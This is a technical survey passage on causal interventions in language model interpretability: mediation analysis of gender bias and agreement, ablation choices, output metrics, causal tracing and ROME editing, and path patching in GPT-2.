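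The total effect reflects the ordinary meaning of the word "man" as well as bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have y = 1 on the nurse prompt, but it would still favour "he" after "The man said that". If its ratio on that second prompt were also 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. So some of the effect that passes through the neurons comes from the ordinary meaning of "man".

The attention experiments used different sentences, many of them from Winobias, a dataset for testing gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer, so the ratio of their probabilities shows which reading the model favors. This time Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and left the occupations alone. The mediator was the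 set of weights an attention head gives to earlier words when it processes the pronoun. Patching these weights changes how much the head draws from each of those words.

| GPT-2 version | Parameters (millions) | Total effect, occupation prompts | Total effect, Winobias | Sum of single-neuron effects, occupation prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distil | 82 | 130.9 | 0.12 | 6.8 |
| Small | 117 | 112.3 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
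| Medium | 345 | 116.0 | 0.77 | 3.5 |
| Large | 774 | 96.9 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| XL | 1,558 | 225.2 | 1.05 | 2.9 |

A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights had total effects of only 0.12 on the occupation prompts and 0.07 on Winobias, so the effects come from training. On Winobias, larger models mostly had larger effects. The occupation prompts showed no steady trend with model size, although the largest model had by far the largest effect. The Winobias figures leave out examples with negative effects and the weakest quarter of those with positive effects. Without this filter, GPT-2 small's effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12, but larger models still tend to have larger effects.

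Vig and colleagues also tried a gender-neutral version, in which "person" replaced the occupation and "they" was the pronoun of interest. The total effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four smaller models. These figures are hard to interpret because "they" in "The accountant said that they" may refer to other people.

### How concentrated the effects were

To find out how many heads carry the effect, Vig and colleagues patched several heads at once. They couldn't try every set, so they used a greedy search, which starts with the head that has the largest indirect effect and repeatedly adds whichever head increases the joint effect most. For comparison, they also selected heads in order of their individual effects, largest first.

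In GPT-2 small, ten heads chosen by the greedy search had as large an effect on Winobias as all 144 heads together. The first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect when Vig and colleagues added them to the set, so the remaining heads have opposing effects that roughly cancel.

Greedy search over neurons would have taken too long, so Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons by individual effect and patched them in batches of 96. In GPT-2 small, patching 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. More than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings (the vectors the model assigns to words before any layer has run) or the first layer. This is expected, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with the embedding of "man" is the same as changing the word. The embeddings as a group must therefore carry all of the total effect, whatever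 the model has learned about nurses.

The last column of the table sums the effects of patching each neuron alone. In GPT-2 small the sum is 4.0, whereas patching all the neurons at once has an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects. But the ratio measure alone could produce much of this gap, because changes to a ratio multiply. Suppose ten neurons each multiply the ratio by about 1.57, regardless of what the others do. Each has an effect of 0.57 alone, and these sum to 5.7. Together they multiply the ratio by about 93, an effect of about 92. If effects were measured as changes in the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio, the ten separate effects would sum to the combined effect.

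The separate effects of attention heads nearly added up to their joint effect, differing by 0.7% to 11.3%. The direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the small change in the input, since swapping one pronoun barely changes the activations and so produces little interaction.

The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predicted text from left to right during testing. Results for BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words, depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations.

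### Subject-verb agreement

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to a grammatical task with a clear right answer. They built sentences of six types, mostly from templates that Lakretz and colleagues had used to study LSTMs, and sampled 300 prompts of each type. The swap changed the subject's number, for example from "author" to "authors". To measure the output, they divided the probability of the wrong verb form by the probability of the right one.

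Total effects on this scale can be very large. If a model prefers the right form by 50 to 1 for both the singular and the plural subject, the swap raises the ratio from 1/50 to 50, a factor of 2,500, so the total effect is 2,499.

| Between subject and verb | Example | Total effect in GPT-2 | Layers where neurons had the most effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The athlete confuses | 1,000 to 5,000 | Rising towards the top |
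| Nothing, but inside a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | 1,000 to 5,000 | Rising towards the top |
| One or two adverbs | The kids gently admire | Higher | The embeddings and the upper-middle layers |
| A phrase with another noun | The mother behind the cars approves | Lower | The embeddings and the upper-middle layers |
| A relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | Lower | The embeddings and the upper-middle layers |

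Finlayson and colleagues found that larger models did not have larger total effects, contrary to what they had expected. They were also surprised that adverbs strengthened the preference for the correct verb form. They suggest that an adverb signals that a verb is coming, which makes both forms more likely but increases the probability of the correct one more. In GPT-2 medium, the preference was always stronger for plural subjects than for singular ones, perhaps because the plural verb, which has no "-s", acts as a default.

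Their main finding concerns the last column. They patched each neuron separately and averaged the effects of the strongest 5% in each layer. When the verb came straight after the subject, the effects grew from layer to layer. When anything stood between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the top. They conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which operates only when subject and verb are adjacent. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns. XLNet showed only the second, which they tentatively attribute to its training on sentences in many word orders.

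The evidence for two mechanisms is weaker than it looks if they patched neurons only at the position of the changed word, as Vig and colleagues did. GPT-2 uses its final layer at each position only to predict the next word, so a patch to the final layer at "kids" can affect the prediction after "The kids" but not the one after "The kids gently". The fall to zero would then follow from the network's design, even if GPT-2 handled both sentences the same way. The same explanation could apply to XLNet, which predicts a missing word from a separate position. The upper-middle peak would still suggest roughly where attention heads collect the subject's number and carry it forward.

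Finlayson and colleagues also compared which neurons were in the top 5% for each type of sentence. In layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, sentence types with similar grammar shared more of these neurons. This is better evidence that the model treats some structures differently, because it concerns particular neurons and not just layers. However, they chose layer 21 because it matched their own ratings of grammatical similarity better than the other layers did.

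They found no consistent pattern for attention heads. The positive and negative effects nearly cancelled, and they suspect the effects may be noise. Yet only attention can move information from one word to another, so when a phrase separates the subject from the verb, some heads must be carrying the subject's number. Patching attention weights could easily miss these heads. A head might attend to the subject whether it is "author" or "authors" and copy its number in both cases, so its weights would hardly change. A researcher would have to patch the head's output to find it.

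### From a large effect to an explanation

An input test of the nurse prompts would have given only the total effect, while patching shows which parts of the network transmit it. But we can't infer what a component computes from a large indirect effect. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the stated gender, the stereotype, the mention of a job and the word itself, and a neuron that responds to any of these could have a large effect on the pronoun. Vig and colleagues had to look at the attention patterns of the strongest heads to form an idea of what they were doing. In one example from GPT-2 small, a head in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical occupation, another head in that layer attended to the words just after that occupation, and a head in layer 4 attended to the other occupation. These observations are useful, but they are the same kind of evidence as recorded activations.

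The work on grammar is also incomplete. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have still done little to test whether different sentence structures rely on the same attention heads. Finlayson and colleagues recommended patching groups of components and studying sentences the model gets wrong.

The choice of replacement word also matters. If Vig and colleagues had replaced "nurse" with "doctor" instead of "man", both prompts would have named a job and neither would have stated a gender, so different neurons might have had the largest effects.

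## Choosing the value a component would otherwise have had

To say what a model would have done if one neuron had been different, we must specify what value the neuron would have had instead. Vig and colleagues ran the nurse prompt with each neuron set to its value for "man", but they could also have used zero, an average or the value for "doctor". Lewis considered a range of alterations to a cause, but each run of a network needs one particular value. Researchers use several methods to choose it, and the same component can look vital under one method and irrelevant under another.

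### What each replacement value asks

| Method | Value the component receives | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | Zero | What if the component contributed nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a dataset | What if it always gave its average response? |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a random input from a dataset | What if it were responding to an unrelated input? |
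| Gaussian noise | Its value after the researcher adds random numbers to the vectors for key words | What if the key words were garbled? |
| Counterfactual prompt | Its value on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect | What if it responded as though that one thing were different? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that harms performance least | How well could the model do without this component's information? |

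(Some papers also use "resample ablation" for patching from a counterfactual prompt.)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 11 when the subject is plural and 9 when it is singular, and the two kinds of subject are equally common. The neuron adds twice its activation to the score for a plural verb, so it adds 22 points when the subject is plural. Zero ablation removes all 22. Replacing the activation with 9, the value from a singular prompt, removes 4, and replacing it with the average, 10, removes 2. Resampling removes 0 or 4 depending on the draw, for an average of 2.

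Most of the 22 points don't depend on the subject's number, because the neuron would add at least 18 whatever the subject was. Zero ablation removes this constant part along with the part that varies. The other methods mostly preserve the part that all the prompts share.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the choice of replacement value can change the result even when the network's workings are known. They studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a written program instead of trained. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head no useful information except the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as necessary, but resampling replaces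 it with identical information, so the connection seems to do nothing.

Earlier researchers had graded three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation answer, even though the methods relied on resampling, and none had fully matched it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score individual connections and graded all three against the resampling answer, where all three scored perfectly.

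Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the replacement values for a neuron on one scale. For a given pair of prompts, let m be the midpoint between the neuron's clean and counterfactual values, and let Δ be the counterfactual value minus the clean one. A replacement value v then has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The clean value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0 and the counterfactual value −1. In the example, m = 10 and Δ = −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −10, far beyond the counterfactual value. For a pair where the neuron moves only from 10.1 to 9.9, setting it to zero gives a dose of −100. Setting a neuron to zero on every prompt therefore makes a much larger change, relative to the contrast, on some prompts than on others.

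We can't correct for this by dividing the effect by the dose, because the effect isn't always proportional to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models on judging whether statements were true or false. The contributions of later units changed almost linearly with dose between +1 and −1, but levelled off beyond −1.

### An average that never occurs

Setting a component to its average instead of zero may still give it a value that the network never produces. Suppose two neurons represent the months as 12 evenly spaced points on a circle, with activations h1 = cos θ and h2 = sin θ. January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The average over the year is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which represents no month.

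A later part of the network may respond to the centre in a way it never responds to a month. Consider this unit:

u = max(0, 1 − |h1| − |h2|)

On the circle, |h1| + |h2| is always at least 1, so u is zero for every month. At the centre, u is 1. Mean ablation removes the information about the month, but it also switches on a unit that is off for every month. If the output changes, we can't tell which of these two effects caused the change.

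Resampling both neurons together avoids the problem, because the replacement is another month. McGrath and colleagues think resampling is probably the most principled kind of ablation for this reason. They stress that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different activations. In this example, u is 1 under mean ablation and 0 in every resampled run.

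Resampling one neuron can still produce a combination of values that doesn't occur naturally. If the network is processing January and we take only h2 from April, we get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping individual neurons must eventually produce such a combination unless every combination of the neurons' separate values occurs naturally.

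In image classifiers, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. This is probably because many units in such networks are usually inactive, so zero is a common value for them and the average is rare. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using each neuron's most common value instead. This suits a single neuron whose values have one clear peak, but the most common values of two neurons may never occur together.

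### The constant that does least harm

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage from the replacement value itself, which may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or give it information that conflicts with everything else it has computed. Researchers studying a component's importance are normally interested in deletion.

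To reduce spoofing, they search for the best constant:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x with the component set to a), M(x))

M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, and L measures how far the altered output is from it. The search for the best constant starts at the component's average value and adjusts it step by step, much as training adjusts weights. No other method that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant. Resampling, for example, amounts to trying many constants, and their average damage can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

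They compared the methods on single attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model chooses between two names. Their counterfactual prompts replaced the names with random ones.

| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from this method (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
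| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

So for a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable without giving the model any information about the prompt. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from counterfactual prompts, and it doesn't require writing such prompts.

The optimal constant can carry information that all the prompts share, such as that a name should come next, but none that is specific to a particular prompt. The result therefore depends on the set of prompts, as it does with an average.

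Li and Janson also use optimal ablation to judge circuits, which are sets of components and connections said to carry out one task. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, circuits of 1,000 connections came 32% closer to the full model's output under optimal ablation than under counterfactual prompts, and 88% closer than under resampling. Researchers had earlier worked out a circuit for this task by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did 29% less damage than the handmade one. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the handmade one did 84% to 85% less damage than it did. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, but their argument depends on the handmade circuit being nearly right.

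Optimal ablation estimates how much a model needs a component's information. It doesn't estimate what the model would have done if the subject had been singular, because the best constant may not be a value the component takes on any prompt.

### Noise or another prompt

Adding Gaussian noise is convenient because it doesn't require a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with word replacement in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the subject of each prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", either by replacing it with a similar one or by adding noise to its word vectors. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary word vectors. They then restored the clean activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the subject's last token, and measured how far the correct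 answer recovered.

The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was only a fifth to a half as high with replacement. The choice of method therefore changes how concentrated the model's factual recall appears to be.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model as well as removing information. In sentences about Mary and John, some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. On clean sentences, these heads put 58% of their attention on that name. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved normally and attended to the name that was now correct. When they added noise to that word instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other.

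Restoring the heads that normally guide this attention recovered the whole logit difference after replacement but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made a first-layer head that normally helps with the task look harmful.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks, since replacement gave sharper ones on some arithmetic tasks. They recommend replacement whenever suitable words exist, because the model then processes two ordinary prompts. The patched run can still be unnatural, since it mixes activations from both prompts.

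The researcher also has to choose what should differ between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the Colosseum:

| Prompts | What patching traces |
| --- | --- |
| "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" | The landmark and the recall of its location |
| "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" | The language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the same prompt with "country" instead of "city" | Which fact about the landmark the model recalls |

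Patching a component that has the same activation on both prompts changes nothing, even if the model relies on it. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" therefore can't reveal a component that only represents that the answer is a country. Zhang and Nanda found that even within one task, the heads that patching detects can depend on which of the names the researcher changes.

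The size of the difference between the prompts also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how noising and denoising rank attention heads. When the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996. In the Mary and John sentences, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. It fell as low as 0.10 in a larger model on a task about years. If a researcher uses a very different prompt and reports only one direction, the other direction might give a very different ranking.

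### What each output measure hides

Researchers must also choose what to measure at the output. Besides the logit difference, they often use the probability of the right answer or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

KL = sum over all words w of P_clean(w) · ln(P_clean(w) / P_patched(w))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Here are three imaginary patches to a model that should answer "Mary":

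| Run | Mary | John | All other words | Logit difference | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Patch A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.79 | 0.25 |
| Patch B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Patch C | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 3.09 | 0.26 |

For simplicity, the KL divergence is computed with all other words grouped as one. The logit difference doesn't change under patch A, which halves the probability of both names. The probability of "Mary" doesn't change under patch B, which triples the probability of "John". The KL divergence is above zero for all three patches, but it is nearly the same for A, which makes the right answer less likely, and C, which makes it more likely.

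Logit difference can also rise when a patch merely damages the model. In a denoising experiment, the counterfactual run may favour "John" by 3 logits. A patch that breaks the model so that it gives both names equal logits raises the logit difference from −3 to 0, which looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately to catch this.

A more basic problem with probability is that the same change in a logit can change it by very different amounts, depending on where it starts. Adding 2 to a word's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. Probability also can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found that this hid a head that makes the right name less likely. In their counterfactual run, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching in this head's output lowered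 it by 0.022, just short of their threshold for detection, although the head was easy to detect by logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability could not be used to detect either of the model's two heads of this kind.

Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when a patch changes which answer the model ranks highest. Both pairs of researchers prefer the logit difference for locating components. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures anyway, because this takes almost no extra computation once the model has run.

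### A circuit score that runs from below zero to above 100%

Miller and colleagues showed how much these choices matter together. They re-examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for GPT-2 small's choice of names. To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and calculate how much of the full model's logit difference remains:

score = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference)

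Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. Their method replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. It did the same to heads in the circuit, except at specified word positions.

Miller and colleagues changed one or more of these choices at a time. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every word position also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. A score above 100% is a warning because it means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain.

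The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit scores 1.75 / 2.05 = 85%. If we score each prompt first, we get 75% and 500%, an average of 288%. On the real circuit, scoring each prompt first also gave substantially higher figures, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

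Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit is tested on. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences suits a researcher who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model chooses between names. A low score under one method therefore doesn't refute a circuit proposed under the other, but not every discrepancy can be excused this way. If a hypothesis specifies connections and word positions, a test of it should specify them too.

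### States the network never enters

One objection to all these methods is that they put a network into states it never enters on its own, so they may show how it behaves when broken rather than how it normally works. Grant and colleagues examined this objection in detail.

They first checked whether interventions produce unnatural activations, using three methods on language models. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations. Another passes activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of features. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions carry a given variable and swaps only those. For each method, they compared the altered activations with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to form the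 other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations.

Such divergence can be harmless. If the next step multiplies an activation vector h by weights W, adding any vector v for which Wv = 0 to h leaves the result unchanged. In the three-unit network, where the weights are 3, 1 and 0, we can set h3 to 1,000 without affecting the output. Divergence is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number and the intervention changes only its size. In both cases, the divergence is harmless for claims about the output, but not for a claim about an intermediate step that did change.

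Divergence becomes harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. In their example, a network takes four numbers and adds up three units, each of which replaces a negative value with zero:

- u1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
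- u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

A total above zero means class A. The natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. Unit u3 is zero for all four inputs.

To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and scores 0.5, so the network answers A. But the whole score comes from u3, which no natural input uses, so this is not how the network normally reaches that answer.

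A harmful divergence can also go unnoticed because it changes the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number c supplied by the context. After the patch above, the network answers A when c is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Without the patch, c would have to exceed 1.25 to produce C. Tests that use only small values of c would not detect this difference.

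In both examples the counterfactual is still true, since the network would have answered A with those activations. But we can't infer from that result how the network handles ordinary inputs.

Grant and colleagues propose reducing divergence by changing how distributed alignment search learns its directions. Normally, it learns them by rewarding swaps that produce the predicted output. They add a penalty for moving the patched vector ĥ away from a natural target t:

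penalty = ½·‖ĥ − t‖² − ½·cos(ĥ, t)

The first term measures the distance between the two vectors, and the second favors vectors that point in the same direction. The target is the average of natural activations with the variable values that the patched vector is supposed to have. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the share of swaps that gave the predicted output.

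They also used simulated activations with ten classes to test a version that applies the penalty only to the directions carrying the variables. Training on the penalty alone gave an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for training on outputs alone. The share of correct outputs was about the same, at 99.9% and 99.7%. The directions learned with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, those with greater divergence tended to perform worse on new classes.

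The penalty is only a partial remedy. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active, and that the penalty also discourages harmless divergence. It works only with methods that learn which directions to change, so it can't be used with ordinary patching, which involves no training. Its target may be unnatural too, because it is an average. In their four-number example, the average of the two class A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0 and so counts as class B.

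They recommend reporting any divergence that could affect later computation and repeating interventions in varied contexts. In small networks, researchers can also check directly whether a patch activates units that no natural input activates.

### Stating the counterfactual in full

A complete claim about a head might be that, over 500 sentences like the Mary and John example, replacing its output at the last word with the value it has when the names are exchanged lowers the average logit difference from 3.5 to 2.3. This specifies the contrast, the set of prompts, the output measure, and which run receives the patch and at which word. Saying only that "this head matters for choosing names" doesn't specify a counterfactual that anyone could test. For a circuit, researchers must also report whether they ablated components or connections, and how they averaged the scores.

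The contrast specifies what would have been different, and the claim applies only to the cases covered by the prompt set. For mean, resample and optimal ablation, the contrast includes the data used to produce the replacement. Miller and colleagues found that computing the averages from more sentences was enough to raise the circuit's score. The report should give the spread across prompts as well as the average.

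Researchers can make a broader claim if a result holds for more than one replacement value. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits for six tasks in five language models by setting their components to zero, then repeated the experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions. If the results had differed, the zero-ablation findings could still have been correct, but only about what happens when those components contribute nothing.

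## Component-level studies of factual recall, name choice and two-step reasoning

Researchers usually measure a component's effect to help work out the steps by which a model gets from a prompt to its answer, which takes many interventions. The best-known attempts study how models recall a single fact, choose between two names, and answer a question that requires two facts in a row.

### Finding where a fact returns

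Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores its facts. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, hides the subject from the model and looks for activations that can bring the answer back:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation.
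2. Run it again, but add random noise to the word vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation, at one word and one layer, to its value from step 1. Let everything downstream recompute, and record how far the probability recovers.

The recovery is a denoising effect, measured in probability. Repeating step 3 for every word and layer gives a map of where recovery occurs.

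Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation helped most at the last word of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, since the model produces its answer there, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream at that subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of what the noise had removed. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

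They then tested whether the middle MLPs recall the fact or only pass on what earlier layers have computed. They restored activations as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the noisy run. Restoring a low layer now had almost no effect, while restoring a higher layer worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead made no such difference. So restoring a low layer's activation brings the fact back only if the MLPs above it can respond to the change, and by the higher layers the MLPs' contribution is already in the residual stream.

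From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention heads later copy the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

The height of the peak depends partly on the use of noise. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, the peak in the same model was much lower.

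### Rewriting a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by changing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP as a lookup table. The neuron activations for "Space Needle" form a key k, and the MLP's output Wk is the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", then change W so that k retrieves v. In its simplest form the change is:

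new W = W + (v − Wk)·kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying the new W by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. A key at right angles to k still retrieves its old value. The full method also accounts for which keys are common in Wikipedia text, to disturb other stored facts as little as possible.

In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so that score alone doesn't favour ROME. On a harder set of false statements, Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits carried over to rewordings without changing the model's answers about other subjects, whereas other methods achieved one at the expense of the other. They took this as confirmation that the MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

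### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference on individual facts. They traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For many of these facts, restoring activations in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 best recovered the answer, although ROME and a related method change facts successfully by editing layers 4 to 9.

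If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit to a layer should work better on the facts that trace to that layer. Hase and colleagues measured an edit's success by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. For most other layers, it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

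Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much unexplained, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added most when the editing task used the same noisy input as tracing.

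Their own explanation is that tracing identifies which activations carry the fact during a forward pass, while editing depends on where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what other layers have added.

The idle unit h3 in the three-unit network is an example. Changing its weight from 0 to −4 lowers the output for a plural subject from 4 to 0. The edit works because h3 carries the subject's number and connects to the output, even though it contributed nothing before. A successful edit therefore shows that a component *could* determine the answer, but it is weak evidence that the component did so originally.

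Much of the tracing result still holds. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing showed the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it edits there than at other tokens. Their finding also agrees with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold a given fact. It is harder to reconcile with the view that ROME's success confirms tracing's map of where facts are stored.

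Researchers still use patching to guide edits, but they now also use it to answer more specific questions. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) studies questions that require two facts. It restores one component at a time and measures separately how well the model recovers the intermediate fact and the final answer.

### The heads that choose a name

Causal tracing maps where information matters, but not which component passes it to which. Wang and colleagues traced those connections for GPT-2 small's choice between two names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a simple procedure gives the right answer: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry it out. In the order in which they act, the heads are:

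| Heads | Number | Word at which they act | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous Token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on where it was |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Use the Previous Token heads' record to find the first "John", and also pass on where it was |
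| S-Inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | Take this information from the second "John" and turn the Name Movers' attention away from the first |
| Name Mover | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | The final "to" | Attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | The final "to" | Copy the name if a researcher ablates the Name Movers |

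The S stands for "subject", which is John. Wang and colleagues don't know why some heads lower the right name's score, but they speculate that these heads limit the model's confidence when it makes a mistake.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching couldn't have produced this table. When a researcher patches a head, every later head that reads its output changes too, so the measured effect lumps all the routes together. Path patching measures the effect of one head, the sender, on one receiver, such as a later head or the output. Wang and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

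1. Run the original sentence and a counterfactual sentence with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender set to its counterfactual value. Freeze every other attention head at its original value, and let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would now get as its input.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the sender back to normal. Give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

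Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks all paths through them. Paths through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" path in this study may include some MLP computation.

Suppose head a copies the input, head b copies a, and the output is y = 2a + 3b. The input is 1 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual run.

| Intervention | a | b | y | Fall in y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 5 | |
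| Activation patching on a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Path patching from a to the output | 0 | 1 (frozen) | 3 | 2 |
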